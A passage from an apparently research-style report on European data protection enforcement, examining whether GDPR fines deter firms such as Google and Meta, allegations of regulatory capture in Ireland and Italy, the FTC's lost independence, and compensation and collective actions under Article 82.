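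I would guess that Google cleared it, since advertisers pay more to reach someone near their shop. But many users would have agreed to location tracking if Google had asked properly, and the profit from them does not count towards G. Some of the assumptions also understate the cost of the breach. Google has paid for similar conduct elsewhere, including $391.5 million to 40 US states (Fortune, 2022).

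The GDPR would have allowed a fine of up to 4% of Alphabet's annual revenue, or about €14 billion based on 2025. With a 50% chance of paying that in September 2026, the break-even gain would be about €3.4 billion, nearly 5% of the regional revenue. Delay did not reduce the present value of the maximum fine, because the cap depends on turnover in the year before the decision. Alphabet's revenue grew from $162 billion in 2019 to $403 billion in 2025, or 16% a year, which is faster than the 10% discount rate. The break-even gain in the table is therefore low mostly because the regulator set the fine at 3% of the maximum. That is within the EDPB's starting range for a breach of low seriousness, though this breach concerned location data and lasted at least twenty months.

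### What companies did after fines

If a fine also lowers a company's share price, the total cost is higher than the fine itself. Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of GDPR infringement fines on the market value of firms*, examined 25 announcements of fines against listed, mostly European companies. They compared each company's share price with the price predicted from the wider market's movements, and found an average loss of about 1% over the three days after the news (€1 billion for a company worth €100 billion). In almost all cases, the loss in market value was far larger than the fine.

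If that result held for the big platforms, it would overturn the Google calculation, but I doubt it does. Twenty-five events is a small sample, and three days is too short to show whether the price recovered. A fall may also mean that investors expect the company to lose income because it has to stop the unlawful practice.

The evidence on tracking suggests that companies respond to the threat of enforcement and relax when enforcement doesn't follow. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside technology companies whose code they load for purposes such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for EU visitors. Sites dropped small suppliers more readily than those owned by Google or Facebook, and market concentration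 rose by 17%. By the end of 2018 the overall effect had disappeared, but it persisted for advertising suppliers, which regulators scrutinised most.

Bouhoula and colleagues (2024) automatically tested cookie notices on 97,000 websites popular in the EU (*Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*). Among the sites that let visitors refuse cookies, 65.4% probably collected their data after they refused. This result, six years after the GDPR took effect, suggests that the owners of most ordinary sites do not expect a fine.

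In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said a fine on their own company would push its decision makers towards compliance, and 61.5% said fines on other organisations would influence their company. The small gap suggests that one fine can affect many firms. But these are opinions about what managers would do, and they come from people who gain standing in their company when managers worry about fines.

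Meta's behaviour is better evidence because it shows what a company actually did. noyb complained on the day the GDPR took effect that Facebook and Instagram had no lawful basis for personalised advertising. In December 2022 the Irish regulator found that Meta could not rely on its contract with users, fined it €390 million and gave it three months to comply. In April 2023 Meta began to rely on legitimate interests instead and kept showing the same kind of adverts. In July the Court of Justice ruled in a German competition case that legitimate interests did not justify such advertising without users' consent. Norway's regulator banned the practice ten days later, and in August it began fining Meta one million kroner (about €90,000) a day. The EDPB extended the ban to the European Economic Area in October.

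Meta did not start asking Europeans to choose between consenting and paying about €10 a month until November 2023. The European Commission later found that this offer broke a different law, the Digital Markets Act, and fined Meta €200 million in April 2025. Meta's European revenue rose from about $27 billion in 2022 to about $31 billion in 2023. The €390 million fine, which the Data Protection Commission still listed as under appeal in April 2026, was about 1.5% of one year's European revenue. Meta responded to that fine by changing its legal argument, and moved to consent after a court and a regulator had ruled out the alternatives.

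A French case followed a similar pattern but moved much faster. In late 2021 the French regulator fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because their websites made it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them. It gave them three months to fix this, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. Google added a "reject all" button across Europe in the spring of 2022. The deadline probably mattered more than the fine, because the change was cheap and specific and the daily penalty would have continued until Google made it. The case did not make Google careful about cookies in general, as the €325 million fine in 2025 shows.

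Some companies do not contest their fines. Linkomies (2025), in *Are data protection fines effective?*, mentions that Vodafone cooperated, improved its processes and paid. Germany had fined it €45 million in June 2025, mainly for weak security and poor control of its partner agencies. Vodafone's business does not depend on these failings, and fixing them cost it no revenue.

### Two face-recognition systems in Spain

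Modest fines and bans have stopped some uses of face recognition. In 2020 Mercadona, Spain's largest supermarket chain, installed cameras in several dozen shops to recognise people whom courts had banned from its premises. The system had to scan the face of everyone who came in, including children. The Spanish regulator fined Mercadona €3.15 million in July 2021. Mercadona abandoned the system and paid €2.52 million, after a discount for prompt payment.

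In November 2025 the same regulator fined Aena, which runs Spain's main airports, about €10 million. Aena had let passengers check in and board with a face scan without first properly assessing the risks, as the law requires for this kind of processing. The regulator also suspended the scans until Aena carried out a valid assessment. Aena said it would appeal. CMS sees the case as a sign of how risky face recognition has become for large operators.

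Mercadona's fine was about 0.01% of its annual sales, a smaller share than Google's, yet the company stopped the surveillance after the regulator objected. The deterrence condition explains this well enough. The gain, G, was tiny because the cameras caught a few banned shoplifters whom security guards could also have caught. The probability of detection, p, was close to 1 because the cameras were in public view and newspapers had written about them.

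The fine may also have been only part of the cause. In February 2021, before the fine, a Barcelona court had refused to let Mercadona use face recognition against two convicted robbers, which undermined the legal case for the system. Press coverage was also bad. Still, both cases suggest that regulators can keep face recognition out of ordinary shops and airports without enormous fines. The same fines might not deter a company that sells face recognition as its main product.

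### Taking the profit away

The most direct reform would be to require authorities to estimate the firm's gain and set the fine above it. The European Commission's 2006 guidelines on EU competition fines already allow it to raise a fine above the improper gains where it is possible to estimate them. German law has a general rule that a fine for an administrative offence should exceed the offender's economic benefit, but the German data protection act excludes GDPR fines from that rule. The EDPB could go some way towards this reform without new legislation by requiring authorities to investigate the gain, which is now an optional factor.

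G is hard to establish because the company has every reason to understate it. Authorities can demand documents, though, and the big platforms constantly run experiments to measure how much a given kind of data adds to advertising revenue. The fine would also have to be a multiple of the gain to make up for a low p. Courts might find a large multiple disproportionate, especially if the authority justified it by pointing to other companies it had failed to catch.

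For routine breaches, making fines more likely may be easier than making them larger. Under the EDPB's method, an authority can set fixed fines for certain kinds of breach and announce them in advance. An unanswered access request or a cookie banner with no refusal button needs little investigation. Spain already does something similar, issuing many small fines. Small fixed fines would not deter a breach that earns hundreds of millions, so authorities would still need to pursue the big cases.

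John Edwards, the UK Information Commissioner, told The Times in November 2024 that he did not believe fines were effective against big technology firms and that they tied up his office in litigation. His office told Infosecurity Magazine that by talking to companies it had persuaded Meta to make it easier for users to object to AI training on their posts, and X to remove personalised adverts for under-18s. The office also says its fines, such as the £12.7 million fine against TikTok over children's data, have produced real improvements. Companies are probably more willing to negotiate when they know the regulator can penalise them.

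Daily penalties suit the problem better than a single fine because the total grows for as long as the firm's gain does. They deter only if the daily amount exceeds the daily profit. Norway fined Meta €90,000 a day, a rate of about €33 million a year, which is small compared with what a company of Meta's size can earn from advertising in a whole country. This may be why Meta continued until the ban spread to the rest of Europe. An authority that has estimated the gain, G, to set a fine could use the same estimate to set the daily rate.

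Authorities can also penalise the people who run a company. A company can offset a manager's fine with higher pay, as Admati and colleagues warn, but it cannot so easily offset a ban on running companies. The UK regulator says its work with the country's Insolvency Service has led to 45 directors being disqualified for an average of six years each. It called them "non-compliant and rogue directors". No one who runs a large platform has yet received such a ban.

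## Have privacy regulators been captured by the firms they oversee?

No one has shown that a European data protection authority has been captured by the companies it regulates. The suspicion has some basis in Ireland, where other authorities repeatedly forced the Data Protection Commission to be stricter with Meta. There is better evidence that regulators have too little money and staff for their caseloads and that they face political pressure, above all in the United States, where the president can now dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will.

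### Four problems that critics call capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the interests of the firms it oversees. In the best-known account, from 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and benefit from it. Critics of privacy regulators also use "capture" for three other problems, which need different evidence and remedies.

| Problem | What would show it | Likely remedy |
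|---|---|---|
| The regulator serves the firms' interests | Decisions that are consistently too lenient, and a link between the leniency and the firms, such as gifts or private assurances | New leadership, outside review of decisions |
| Staff move between firm and regulator | Officials who decide cases about a former employer, or who go easy on a future one | Waiting periods, and rules that keep officials out of such cases |
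| Too little money or staff | Growing backlogs, and delay in cases against small firms as well as large ones | A larger budget |
| Political pressure | Threats or dismissals by a government, followed by dropped cases or smaller fines | Legal protection against dismissal and instructions |

All four can lead to slow cases and small fines, so delay alone does not show which one is responsible. The content of the decisions is more informative. An authority that is only short of staff should decide late, but about as strictly as other authorities. We can check this using the EDPB's rulings on the lead authority's draft decisions.

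### The Irish drafts

In four cases against large platforms, the EDPB required the Irish regulator to reconsider its planned fine or to impose one where it had planned none.

| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach (2020) | €135,000 to €275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, information given to users (2021) | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
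| Facebook and Instagram, personalised adverts (2022) | €46 million to €59 million | €390 million |
| Facebook, data transfers to the United States (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

The final fines exceed the drafts by at least €1.7 billion, about 42% of everything Ireland had imposed by April 2026.

The Irish regulator and the EDPB also disagreed about the law. In the advertising case, the Irish draft accepted Meta's central argument that its contract with users allowed personalised adverts, but the EDPB rejected that argument. The EDPB also told the Irish regulator to investigate Meta's use of sensitive data. The regulator asked the EU's General Court to annul that instruction, arguing that the EDPB had no power to order a new inquiry, but the court dismissed the case in January 2025. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, calculated in 2023 that the EDPB had overruled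 three quarters of Ireland's decisions in major cross-border cases.

All four corrections to the Irish regulator's drafts went against the company. If the regulator had simply made mistakes, some of its drafts should have been too harsh. Understaffing can explain why an inquiry took years, but not why a finished draft proposed no fine for Meta.

A more innocent explanation is that the lead authority has to defend its decision in court, while the authorities that object lose nothing if it is overturned. This gives the Irish regulator a reason to be cautious that the others lack, and Luxembourg's loss of its Amazon fine suggests that the risk is real. Caution has sometimes helped. According to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Irish High Court in June 2026 upheld the regulator's findings that TikTok had unlawfully transferred data to China, and its right to fine the company.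 The court left the amount for a later judgment and proposed to send the corrective orders back to the regulator.

The pattern has also changed. Other authorities raised no objections to the draft decisions behind the largest Irish fines of 2024 and 2025, which were €310 million for LinkedIn, €342 million for Meta in two cases and €530 million for TikTok. Helen Dixon, who had run the Irish regulator alone since 2014, left in early 2024, and two commissioners took over. The new leadership may be stricter, or the regulator may have learned what the other authorities would accept. Either explanation is hard to reconcile with the regulator working for the platforms.

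Defenders of Ireland's regulator can also point to the value of its fines, but this is weaker evidence against capture than it looks. Ireland accounted for 57% of the value of the fines that DLA Piper had counted by January 2026, and for eight of the ten largest. However, it supervises most of the richest platforms, so even a lenient Irish regulator would probably impose the most in fines. Much of the Irish total also comes from fines that the EDPB increased, and Ireland has collected only 0.5% of what it has imposed.

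### A former Meta lobbyist as commissioner

In September 2025 the Irish government named Niamh Sweeney as the third commissioner of its privacy regulator, for a five-year term. Sweeney had spent more than six years at Meta, according to noyb, which described the regulator as "notoriously pro-business" even before the appointment. She was head of public policy at Facebook Ireland and then WhatsApp's director of public policy for Europe. She left Meta in 2021, according to The Record's *Former Meta lobbyist's appointment to Irish data commission 'conflict of interest'*. Her work for WhatsApp therefore overlapped with the inquiry that led to its €225 million fine, which the regulator is still defending in court.

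More than 40 civil society organisations wrote to the EU's justice commissioner in October 2025 to express "extreme concern", PYMNTS (2025) reported. Two weeks later the ICCL complained formally to the European Commission that Ireland had not ensured a fair appointment. The complaint relied on a Court of Justice judgment against Germany that requires data protection authorities to be "above any suspicion of partiality".

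The most specific criticisms concern the selection panel. The ICCL objected that the panel included no technical experts, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL complains to EU about DPC appointment* (2025). The Irish Examiner's *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission* reports that one panel member had worked as a lawyer for big technology interests and that a rival candidate complained officially about this. Ireland's Department of Justice said it was "fully satisfied" with the appointment.

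A Commission spokesperson told RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, that the Commission had no power to act on such appointments. But it has taken Germany, Austria and Hungary to the Court of Justice for failing to protect the independence of their data protection authorities, and won all three cases. Those cases concerned government supervision of the authority or the early removal of its head, so a challenge to the choice of one commissioner would be new.

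The argument for hiring people like Sweeney is that they know how the companies work. A former colleague made the case for her in the Irish Examiner's *Big Tech defector Niamh Sweeney may be a vital asset*. Financial regulators often hire from banks for the same reason. The risk is that a commissioner will see disputes as the old employer does, even without bribery or bad faith. Sweeney is one of three commissioners, which limits the effect one person can have.

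Sweeney's appointment can't explain the lenient drafts, because the last one came years before it. It is also too soon to judge her record. The fines on Google and Tinder's operator came after she took office in October 2025, but both inquiries opened years earlier. A better test will be how the regulator treats Meta over the next few years, and whether she takes part in those decisions.

### A small regulator with a growing caseload

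Ireland was badly unprepared to supervise the platforms. In 2014, when Facebook and Google already had their European headquarters in Dublin, the regulator had about 30 staff and a budget of under €2 million. By 2024 it had more than 200 staff and about €28 million. Meta's revenue that year was about $164 billion, so the company took in as much as the regulator's annual budget in less than two hours.

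The regulator is receiving cases faster than it can conclude them. In 2025 it received 16,160 new cases, 45% more than in 2024, and concluded 11,734, 12% more, according to McCann FitzGerald. It therefore ended the year with over 4,400 more open cases than it began with. Inquiries into smaller companies also take a long time, as the Tinder inquiry shows. The growing backlog and the delays are consistent with a shortage of staff.

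The regulator also settled 163 of the 208 cross-border complaints it concluded in 2025 through amicable resolution, in which the company satisfies the complainant and the regulator makes no finding against it. Like the early closures that the EU will allow from 2027, this can help the complainant sooner but brings no fine. An overworked regulator and a captured one would both have reason to like this procedure, so the number of settlements is weak evidence for either explanation.

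### The investigation of Italy's board

The most serious allegations of corruption concern Italy's authority, the Garante, which was known for being tough on American technology companies. On 15 January 2026 finance police searched its headquarters. Rome prosecutors were investigating all four board members: president Pasquale Stanzione, vice-president Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, and members Agostino Ghiglia and Guido Scorza. The case followed reports on the television programme *Report* about the board's spending. Stanzione told reporters he was "absolutely serene", according to Reuters' *Italy's privacy watchdog, scourge of US big tech, hit by corruption probe* (2026).

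The prosecutors suspect embezzlement and corruption. The embezzlement allegation is that the board members claimed expenses unrelated to their work. If true, that would be a misuse of public money, but not capture.

The corruption allegation that Cimmarusti describes in *Searches at the Garante della Privacy* fits the definition much better, though prosecutors have yet to prove it. It combines a benefit from the firm, a lenient outcome and a personal connection. The prosecutors allege that the board gave the airline ITA Airways only a formal sanction for irregularities in its monitoring of communications and its data records, and that board members received executive-class loyalty cards worth €6,000 each. In 2022 and 2023 the airline's data protection officer was a lawyer from a firm that Scorza had founded and where his wife was still a partner.

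The link to AI-enabled surveillance is much less certain. According to Prima Pagina News (2026), *Report*'s presenter, Sigfrido Ranucci, wrote that the investigation also concerned the authority's failure to fine Meta over its first camera glasses, the Ray-Ban Stories. But Cimmarusti's account of the accusations mentions only the airline.

Scorza resigned soon after the searches. He denied responsibility but wrote that the authority needed credibility, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor*. The authority's secretary general, Angelo Fanizza, had left two months earlier. He left after a request to monitor employees' emails to find out who had been giving *Report* information, according to L'Unione Sarda's *From the butcher to the hairdresser*. Fanizza became a witness in the investigation.

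The other three board members stayed and were still deciding cases in July 2026. In June the Court of Auditors, which polices public spending, demanded explanations from all four original members for about €11,000 of expenses from 2021, including taxi rides and purchases from a butcher. The sum is small, but it covers only the last year before the time limit expired. Investigators say the board's costs rose 46% between 2021 and 2024, according to Ottopagine's *Garante Privacy, la Corte dei conti indaga sulle spese del collegio* (2026).

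In November the criminal investigation was still open, and the authority was in a new dispute over proposed pay rises of up to €50,000, according to Zazoom's *Garante della privacy si apre il caso sulla proposta di aumento* (2026).

Enforcement did not collapse during the scandal. Radiocor's *Privacy* reports that the authority took 506 corrective or punitive measures in 2025 and collected €37.7 million, almost twice what Ireland has collected since 2020. Even if the prosecutors prove the airline allegation, that would show that one firm bought leniency in one case, not that the authority generally serves industry.

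### Pressure from Washington

The American government has openly sided with its companies against European fines. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly called on the government to defend them. The following month President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines, taxes and rules aimed at American companies. In April the European Commission fined Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act, and the White House called the fines "economic extortion". In September Trump threatened a trade investigation after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case. In December the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, accusing them of seeking to censor American platforms.

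Most of these threats concerned competition, online content and tax, where the European Commission plays a leading role. The Commission also negotiates the EU's trade deals, so trade threats give it a direct reason to hold back. National data protection authorities do not negotiate trade, and Article 52 of the GDPR forbids them to take instructions from anyone. Foreign pressure is therefore more likely to weaken privacy enforcement by changing the law than by swaying these authorities. The Commission is already proposing to relax parts of the GDPR, including for AI training. It presents those changes as simplification, so it is hard to tell how much American pressure contributed.

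The fines show no clear retreat by regulators. DLA Piper found that European fines totalled about €1.2 billion in the year to January 2026, roughly the same as the year before. France fined Google over cookies in the same week of September 2025 that Trump threatened the trade investigation.

The Irish record is more ambiguous. Between December 2024 and September 2026, Ireland fined no large American platform, and its one big fine went to TikTok, then under Chinese ownership. Fear of Washington could explain this, but Irish inquiries take so long that a 21-month gap could easily be chance, and the gap ended with the Google fine.

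### The end of the FTC's independence

US law now gives the president political control over the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal privacy enforcer. The FTC has five seats with seven-year terms, and by statute the president could remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The reason given in their termination letters was that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*.

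On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the statutory protection against removal was unconstitutional, overturning a precedent from 1935. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the ruling also lets the president dismiss the heads of many other agencies.

The ruling puts the FTC under the president's influence, which is different from capture by industry but could lead to it. A company on good terms with the White House may now expect a lower chance of a penalty (p in the deterrence condition), and a company on bad terms a higher one, for reasons unrelated to how they treat people's data.

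The ruling also threatens the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which more than 3,700 organisations use to receive personal data from Europe. The European Commission approved it in 2023, after the Court of Justice had struck down two earlier arrangements. According to Skadden's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), the Commission's decision relied partly on the FTC's independence and cited the limits on removing commissioners that the Supreme Court has now abolished.

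Under the GDPR, the European Commission must consider whether a country has an independent supervisory authority before it approves transfers of personal data there. Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) argues that independence is therefore a precondition for approval, and that a regulator is not independent if the president can dismiss its members without cause. The Supreme Court did not settle whether the president can also give the FTC direct orders, but by this argument the power of dismissal is enough to end the FTC's independence.

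US and EU officials both dispute this. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) quotes Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, as seeing no "practical impact" because the FTC can still enforce companies' commitments. That doesn't answer the European objection, which is about who controls the FTC's powers. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly affected the commercial side of the framework and left other legal tools for transfers intact. But the EDPB was worried enough to ask the Commission in July to review the framework, and in November Klingvall said the matter was under "ongoing assessment".

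The framework remains in force for now. The French politician Philippe Latombe lost a challenge to it and is appealing to the Court of Justice. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who brought down both previous arrangements, was preparing another case in August but had not filed it by 19 November. Verfassungsblog suggests that the president could repair the problem with an executive order protecting the FTC's independence in European data cases. But Trump has already removed the Democratic members of the bodies that oversee American intelligence agencies' access to European data, and they say this broke the executive order meant to protect them.

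## What can people recover under European data protection law, alone or together?

People who sue a company in the EU over leaked data or unlawful tracking can usually expect between €100 and €3,000 if they win, but most of those affected never sue. Courts may only compensate people for the harm they suffered, so they cannot award more when a company broke the law deliberately or profited from it. Collective lawsuits could combine these small sums into large payouts, but most have spent years on procedural questions, and victims have so far received very little.

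### The three conditions

To win compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR, a claimant must prove that the company broke the regulation, that they suffered damage, and that the breach caused it. The company can avoid paying if it proves that it was not responsible in any way for the event that caused the damage.

The Court of Justice held in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026) that wrongly refusing to show someone their own data can lead to compensation, so the breach does not have to involve collecting or leaking data. Causation is usually easy to prove when the company did the tracking itself, but harder after a leak, because the same email address may have leaked from several companies. Most litigation is about damage, since few people lose money when a company profiles them or a stranger copies their phone number.

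### What counts as damage

The leading case concerned profiling by Austria's postal company, Österreichische Post, which used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings and linked one man to a party he wanted nothing to do with. He asked for €1,000 for the distress this caused him. In May 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a breach of the law does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation, unlike under American laws with statutory damages. It also ruled that the harm need not reach a certain level of seriousness, so even minor distress can count if the claimant proves it.

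In December 2023 the court held that fear of data misuse can be non-material damage even if no misuse ever happens. Hackers had broken into Bulgaria's tax agency, Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite, and published data on millions of people. One of them sued because she feared that someone would misuse her data or blackmail her. Merely alleging such a fear is not enough, and national courts must check that it is well founded.

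In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in two German cases that damages only compensate for harm. In the first, the legal publisher juris had kept sending advertising to a lawyer who had objected to it. He argued that the award should reflect the number and seriousness of the breaches, as a fine would. The court ruled in April that the criteria for fines do not apply to damages. In the second, thieves had stolen customers' data from the investment app Scalable Capital. The German judges asked, among other things, whether identity theft requires the thief to have actually assumed the person's identity, as CMS's *Neues vom EuGH zum DSGVO-Schadensersatz* describes. The court ruled in June that a small award is acceptable if the harm is small and the award covers it in full. In October it added that an apology can be enough if it makes up for the whole harm.

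The same month, in a case about Bulgaria's company register, the court said that losing control over one's data can be damage even if nobody misuses it. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a bank employee sent a message about a job applicant to the wrong person. *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU* (Allnutt and Becker, 2026) explains that fear or annoyance can qualify as damage if the applicant shows he felt it, and that judges must ignore how much the company was at fault. If the applicant also obtains an injunction against another disclosure, judges may not reduce his damages because of it, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies injunctive relief and non-material damages under the GDPR*.

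In *Brillen Rottler* (March 2026), the EU Court of Justice restated the rules on loss of control, well-founded fear and proof of damage, and applied them to people who don't know whether a company has used their data. They too must show that they actually suffered from the uncertainty.

The rulings leave some room for disagreement over whether loss of control is itself the damage or only a cause of it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice takes the first view. Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026) reports that the court again treated mere loss of control as damage in a November 2025 ruling on a music-streaming service whose users' data had appeared on the darknet. The court added that an earlier leak of the same data can affect only the amount of compensation. Allnutt and Becker consider it an open question whether someone can lose control over data they had already made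 public. The answer matters for face search because most scraped photographs were public when the company copied them.

### What courts have awarded

National courts set the amounts under their own rules, and German judges have published the most figures. Their starting point is the Facebook leak. In 2018 and 2019, unknown people used Facebook's phone-number search to match numbers to profiles, and in April 2021 data from more than 500 million users appeared online, according to DLA Piper. In November 2024 the Federal Court of Justice found that about €100 could be suitable compensation for mere loss of control over personal data. According to Loschelder (2024), the court also thought that Facebook's default setting, which let everyone find a profile by its phone number, probably violated the GDPR's rule against using more data than necessary.

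The EU's General Court has awarded both less and far more than German judges typically do. In January 2025 it ordered the European Commission to pay a German citizen, Thomas Bindl, €400 because a Commission website had sent his IP address to Meta in the United States when he signed in through Facebook. JD Supra's *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure* reports that the court awarded that sum to an academic after the EU's anti-fraud office unlawfully disclosed data about them. A university had withdrawn its offer of a professorship, citing the allegations against the academic, and there was medical evidence of harm to the academic's health. Both cases fall under separate rules for EU institutions, so they are only a loose guide to claims against companies.

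The most important awards for surveillance concern Meta's "Business Tools", code that websites and apps install to share visitors' data with Meta. According to Oberlandesgericht Naumburg's *Schadensersatz wegen unerlaubter Datenverarbeitung durch Meta* (2026), the tools let Meta follow every click, search and purchase on thousands of websites and apps until November 2023, even when people were not logged in to Facebook or Instagram. PPC Land's *Thuringia's court hits Meta with €3,000 damages for tracking without consent* gives the example of visits to fertility clinic and addiction service websites, which Meta could add to a user's profile.

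German appeal courts have awarded these sums per claimant:

| Court | Date | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Munich | 18 December 2025 | €750 |
| Dresden (four cases) | 3 February 2026 | €1,500 each |
| Jena | 2 March 2026 | €3,000 |
| Brandenburg, 11th panel | 15 July 2026 | €500 |
| Brandenburg, 4th panel | 5 August 2026 | €2,000 |
| Hamm | 28 September 2026 | €750 |
| Schleswig | 11 November 2026 | €1,600 |

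The Munich figure comes from OLG München's *Ansprüche aufgrund der Nutzung von Drittanbieter-Tools durch Plattformbetreiber* (2025), and the Jena figure from Digital Policy Alert's *Higher Regional Court of Jena ordered Meta Group to pay EUR 3'000* (2026). The legal blogger Rolf Albrecht reported the four most recent in two notes titled *OLG Brandenburg* (2026), and in *OLG Hamm* (2026) and *OLG Schleswig* (2026).

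The median of these awards is €1,500, fifteen times the suggested figure for the Facebook leak. Oberlandesgericht Dresden's *Meta Konzern zu Schadensersatz und Unterlassung verurteilt* (2026) explains that the sum is higher because tracking on this scale can make people feel that someone is watching everything they do. Claimants therefore did not need to show psychological harm or prove that they had visited a website with Meta's code on it. Not having to prove a visit matters for AI-enabled surveillance generally, because people can rarely prove what a company has collected about them.

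Even so, the outcome depends heavily on the judge. Two panels of the Brandenburg court awarded €500 and €2,000 three weeks apart. Munich gave €750 to a woman with health problems, and heise online's *Why Meta Platforms' data collection is illegal* infers that a healthy claimant would probably have received less there. The lower courts varied even more. According to heise online's *German-Austrian attack on Meta's business model*, one Berlin law firm had about 7,000 such cases in 2025. Courts had decided around 2,000, and the firm's clients had won about 700 of those, with awards from €100 to €10,000. None of those judgments was final.

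### Why compensation alone deters weakly

Suppose a company unlawfully tracks a million people and causes each of them €500 of harm, or €500 million in total. If 1% of them sue and win €500 each, the company pays €5 million. For the company to pay for all the harm, each successful claimant would have to receive €50,000, or 100 times their own loss. Polinsky and Shavell recommend multiplying damages in this way when wrongdoers often escape liability, but after *juris* and *Scalable Capital* European judges cannot do so.

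Under the rule, the award also does not depend on whether the company tracked people by mistake or after weighing the risks, or on how much it profited. If the company earns more from each user's data than the harm that user can prove, the breach may be profitable even if everyone sues.

However, there are good reasons not to use damages as punishment. The GDPR already punishes companies through fines, and punitive damages would give the extra money to whoever happened to sue. The Court of Justice has also said that the right to compensation is likely to discourage companies from repeating a breach. That is true if enough people use the right, but the main weakness in practice is that too few do.

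### A mass claim compared with a fine

Facebook's compensation bill for its data leak depends heavily on how many people claim. Excluding legal costs, the bill is N × s × A, where N is the number of people affected, s the share who claim successfully and A the average award. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, put N at six million for Germany. If all of them won €100 each, the company would owe €600 million.

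The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) filed a collective action in December 2024, before the claims expired at the end of that year (vzbv's *Following BGH ruling on Facebook data leak* (2024)). By October 2025 more than 14,000 people, or 0.23% of those affected, had joined, according to MLex's *Meta data release lawsuit to start on Oct 10* (2025). The table shows the cost at that participation rate and at higher ones, for both the €100 award and the €1,500 that the Dresden court awarded for tracking.

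| Share who claim | Claimants | Cost at €100 each | Cost at €1,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23% | 14,000 | €1.4 million | €21 million |
| 1% | 60,000 | €6 million | €90 million |
| 10% | 600,000 | €60 million | €900 million |
| 100% | 6,000,000 | €600 million | €9 billion |

The Irish regulator fined Meta €265 million over the same leak in November 2022. To match that at €100 each, 2.65 million Germans would have to claim, or 44% of those affected. At €1,500 each, 177,000 people would be enough, or about 3%. The comparison slightly overstates the fine, because it covers the whole EU and Meta was still contesting it in April 2026. Other Germans have sued individually over the leak, but even ten times as many claimants at €100 each would cost Meta far less than the fine.

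Tracking claims come closer to hurting Meta, but there are still too few of them to do so. If all 7,000 of the Berlin firm's clients won €1,500 each, Meta would owe €10.5 million. heise online estimates that Meta earns about a billion dollars a week from tailored advertising in Europe, so it would earn that sum back in roughly two hours.

The injunctions in these cases may cost Meta more than the damages. The Dresden and Munich courts ordered it to stop processing the successful claimants' data in this way, with a penalty of up to €250,000 per violation. The orders protect only those claimants, but Meta's code runs on other companies' websites and collects data from everyone who visits them. To comply, Meta may have to rebuild the tools to recognise and exclude the claimants. According to heise online, there is no efficient way to do this.

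### Suing together in the EU

The simplest way to raise s is to include people automatically. The EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020, which member states had to apply from June 2023, allows approved consumer organisations to sue for injunctions and compensation, including for breaches of the GDPR. Each country chooses whether consumers must opt in or opt out, but people who live abroad must always opt in. The directive discourages punitive damages and makes the loser pay the winner's costs.

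Germany chose an opt-in system, in which people enter their claims in a public register. Registering is free and stops the claim from expiring. In the Facebook case, claimants want €100 each, or up to €600 if more sensitive data leaked. Only 14,000 people have joined, which suggests that few will register for €100. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg's *Facebook-Datenleck* (2026) reports that the Hamburg court suggested a settlement in March 2026, then suspended the case when talks failed and asked the Court of Justice which procedural conditions apply. Thieves copied the data in 2018 and 2019, so even if the Court of Justice rules quickly, claimants will have waited most of a decade.

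A larger action concerns Meta's tracking tools. The Austrian consumer association VSV sued on behalf of German Facebook and Instagram users, and is asking for €5,000 per adult and €10,000 for anyone Meta tracked as a minor. It has also sued in Austria. Freund, in *Padronus Finances Collective Action Against Meta Over Illegal Surveillance*, calls the action the largest collective action ever filed in the German-speaking world. Padronus, a litigation funder, is paying for the lawsuit and will receive 9.5% of the compensation if it succeeds and nothing if it fails.

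German law caps a funder's share at 10% in these actions. The cap protects claimants, but it also makes small claims unprofitable to fund. A funder with a 9.5% share of 14,000 awards of €100 would earn €133,000, which would not pay for years of litigation against Meta. If the awards were €5,000 each, it would earn €6.65 million. Funders therefore have reason to back cases about tracking rather than data leaks, and to seek the highest sum they can defend.

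In April 2026, the Milan court also admitted a collective action over the Facebook leak. Verbraucherzentrale Südtirol, the consumer group that brought it, says the leak affected more than 35 million Italian users (*Sammelklage gegen Facebook*). The group's lawyer wants more than €2,000 per person (stol.it's *Meta-Klage*), and the next hearing is set for October 2026. If every affected Italian received €2,000, Meta would owe €70 billion, nearly half its worldwide revenue for 2024, so the award will surely be lower or the number of claimants very small.

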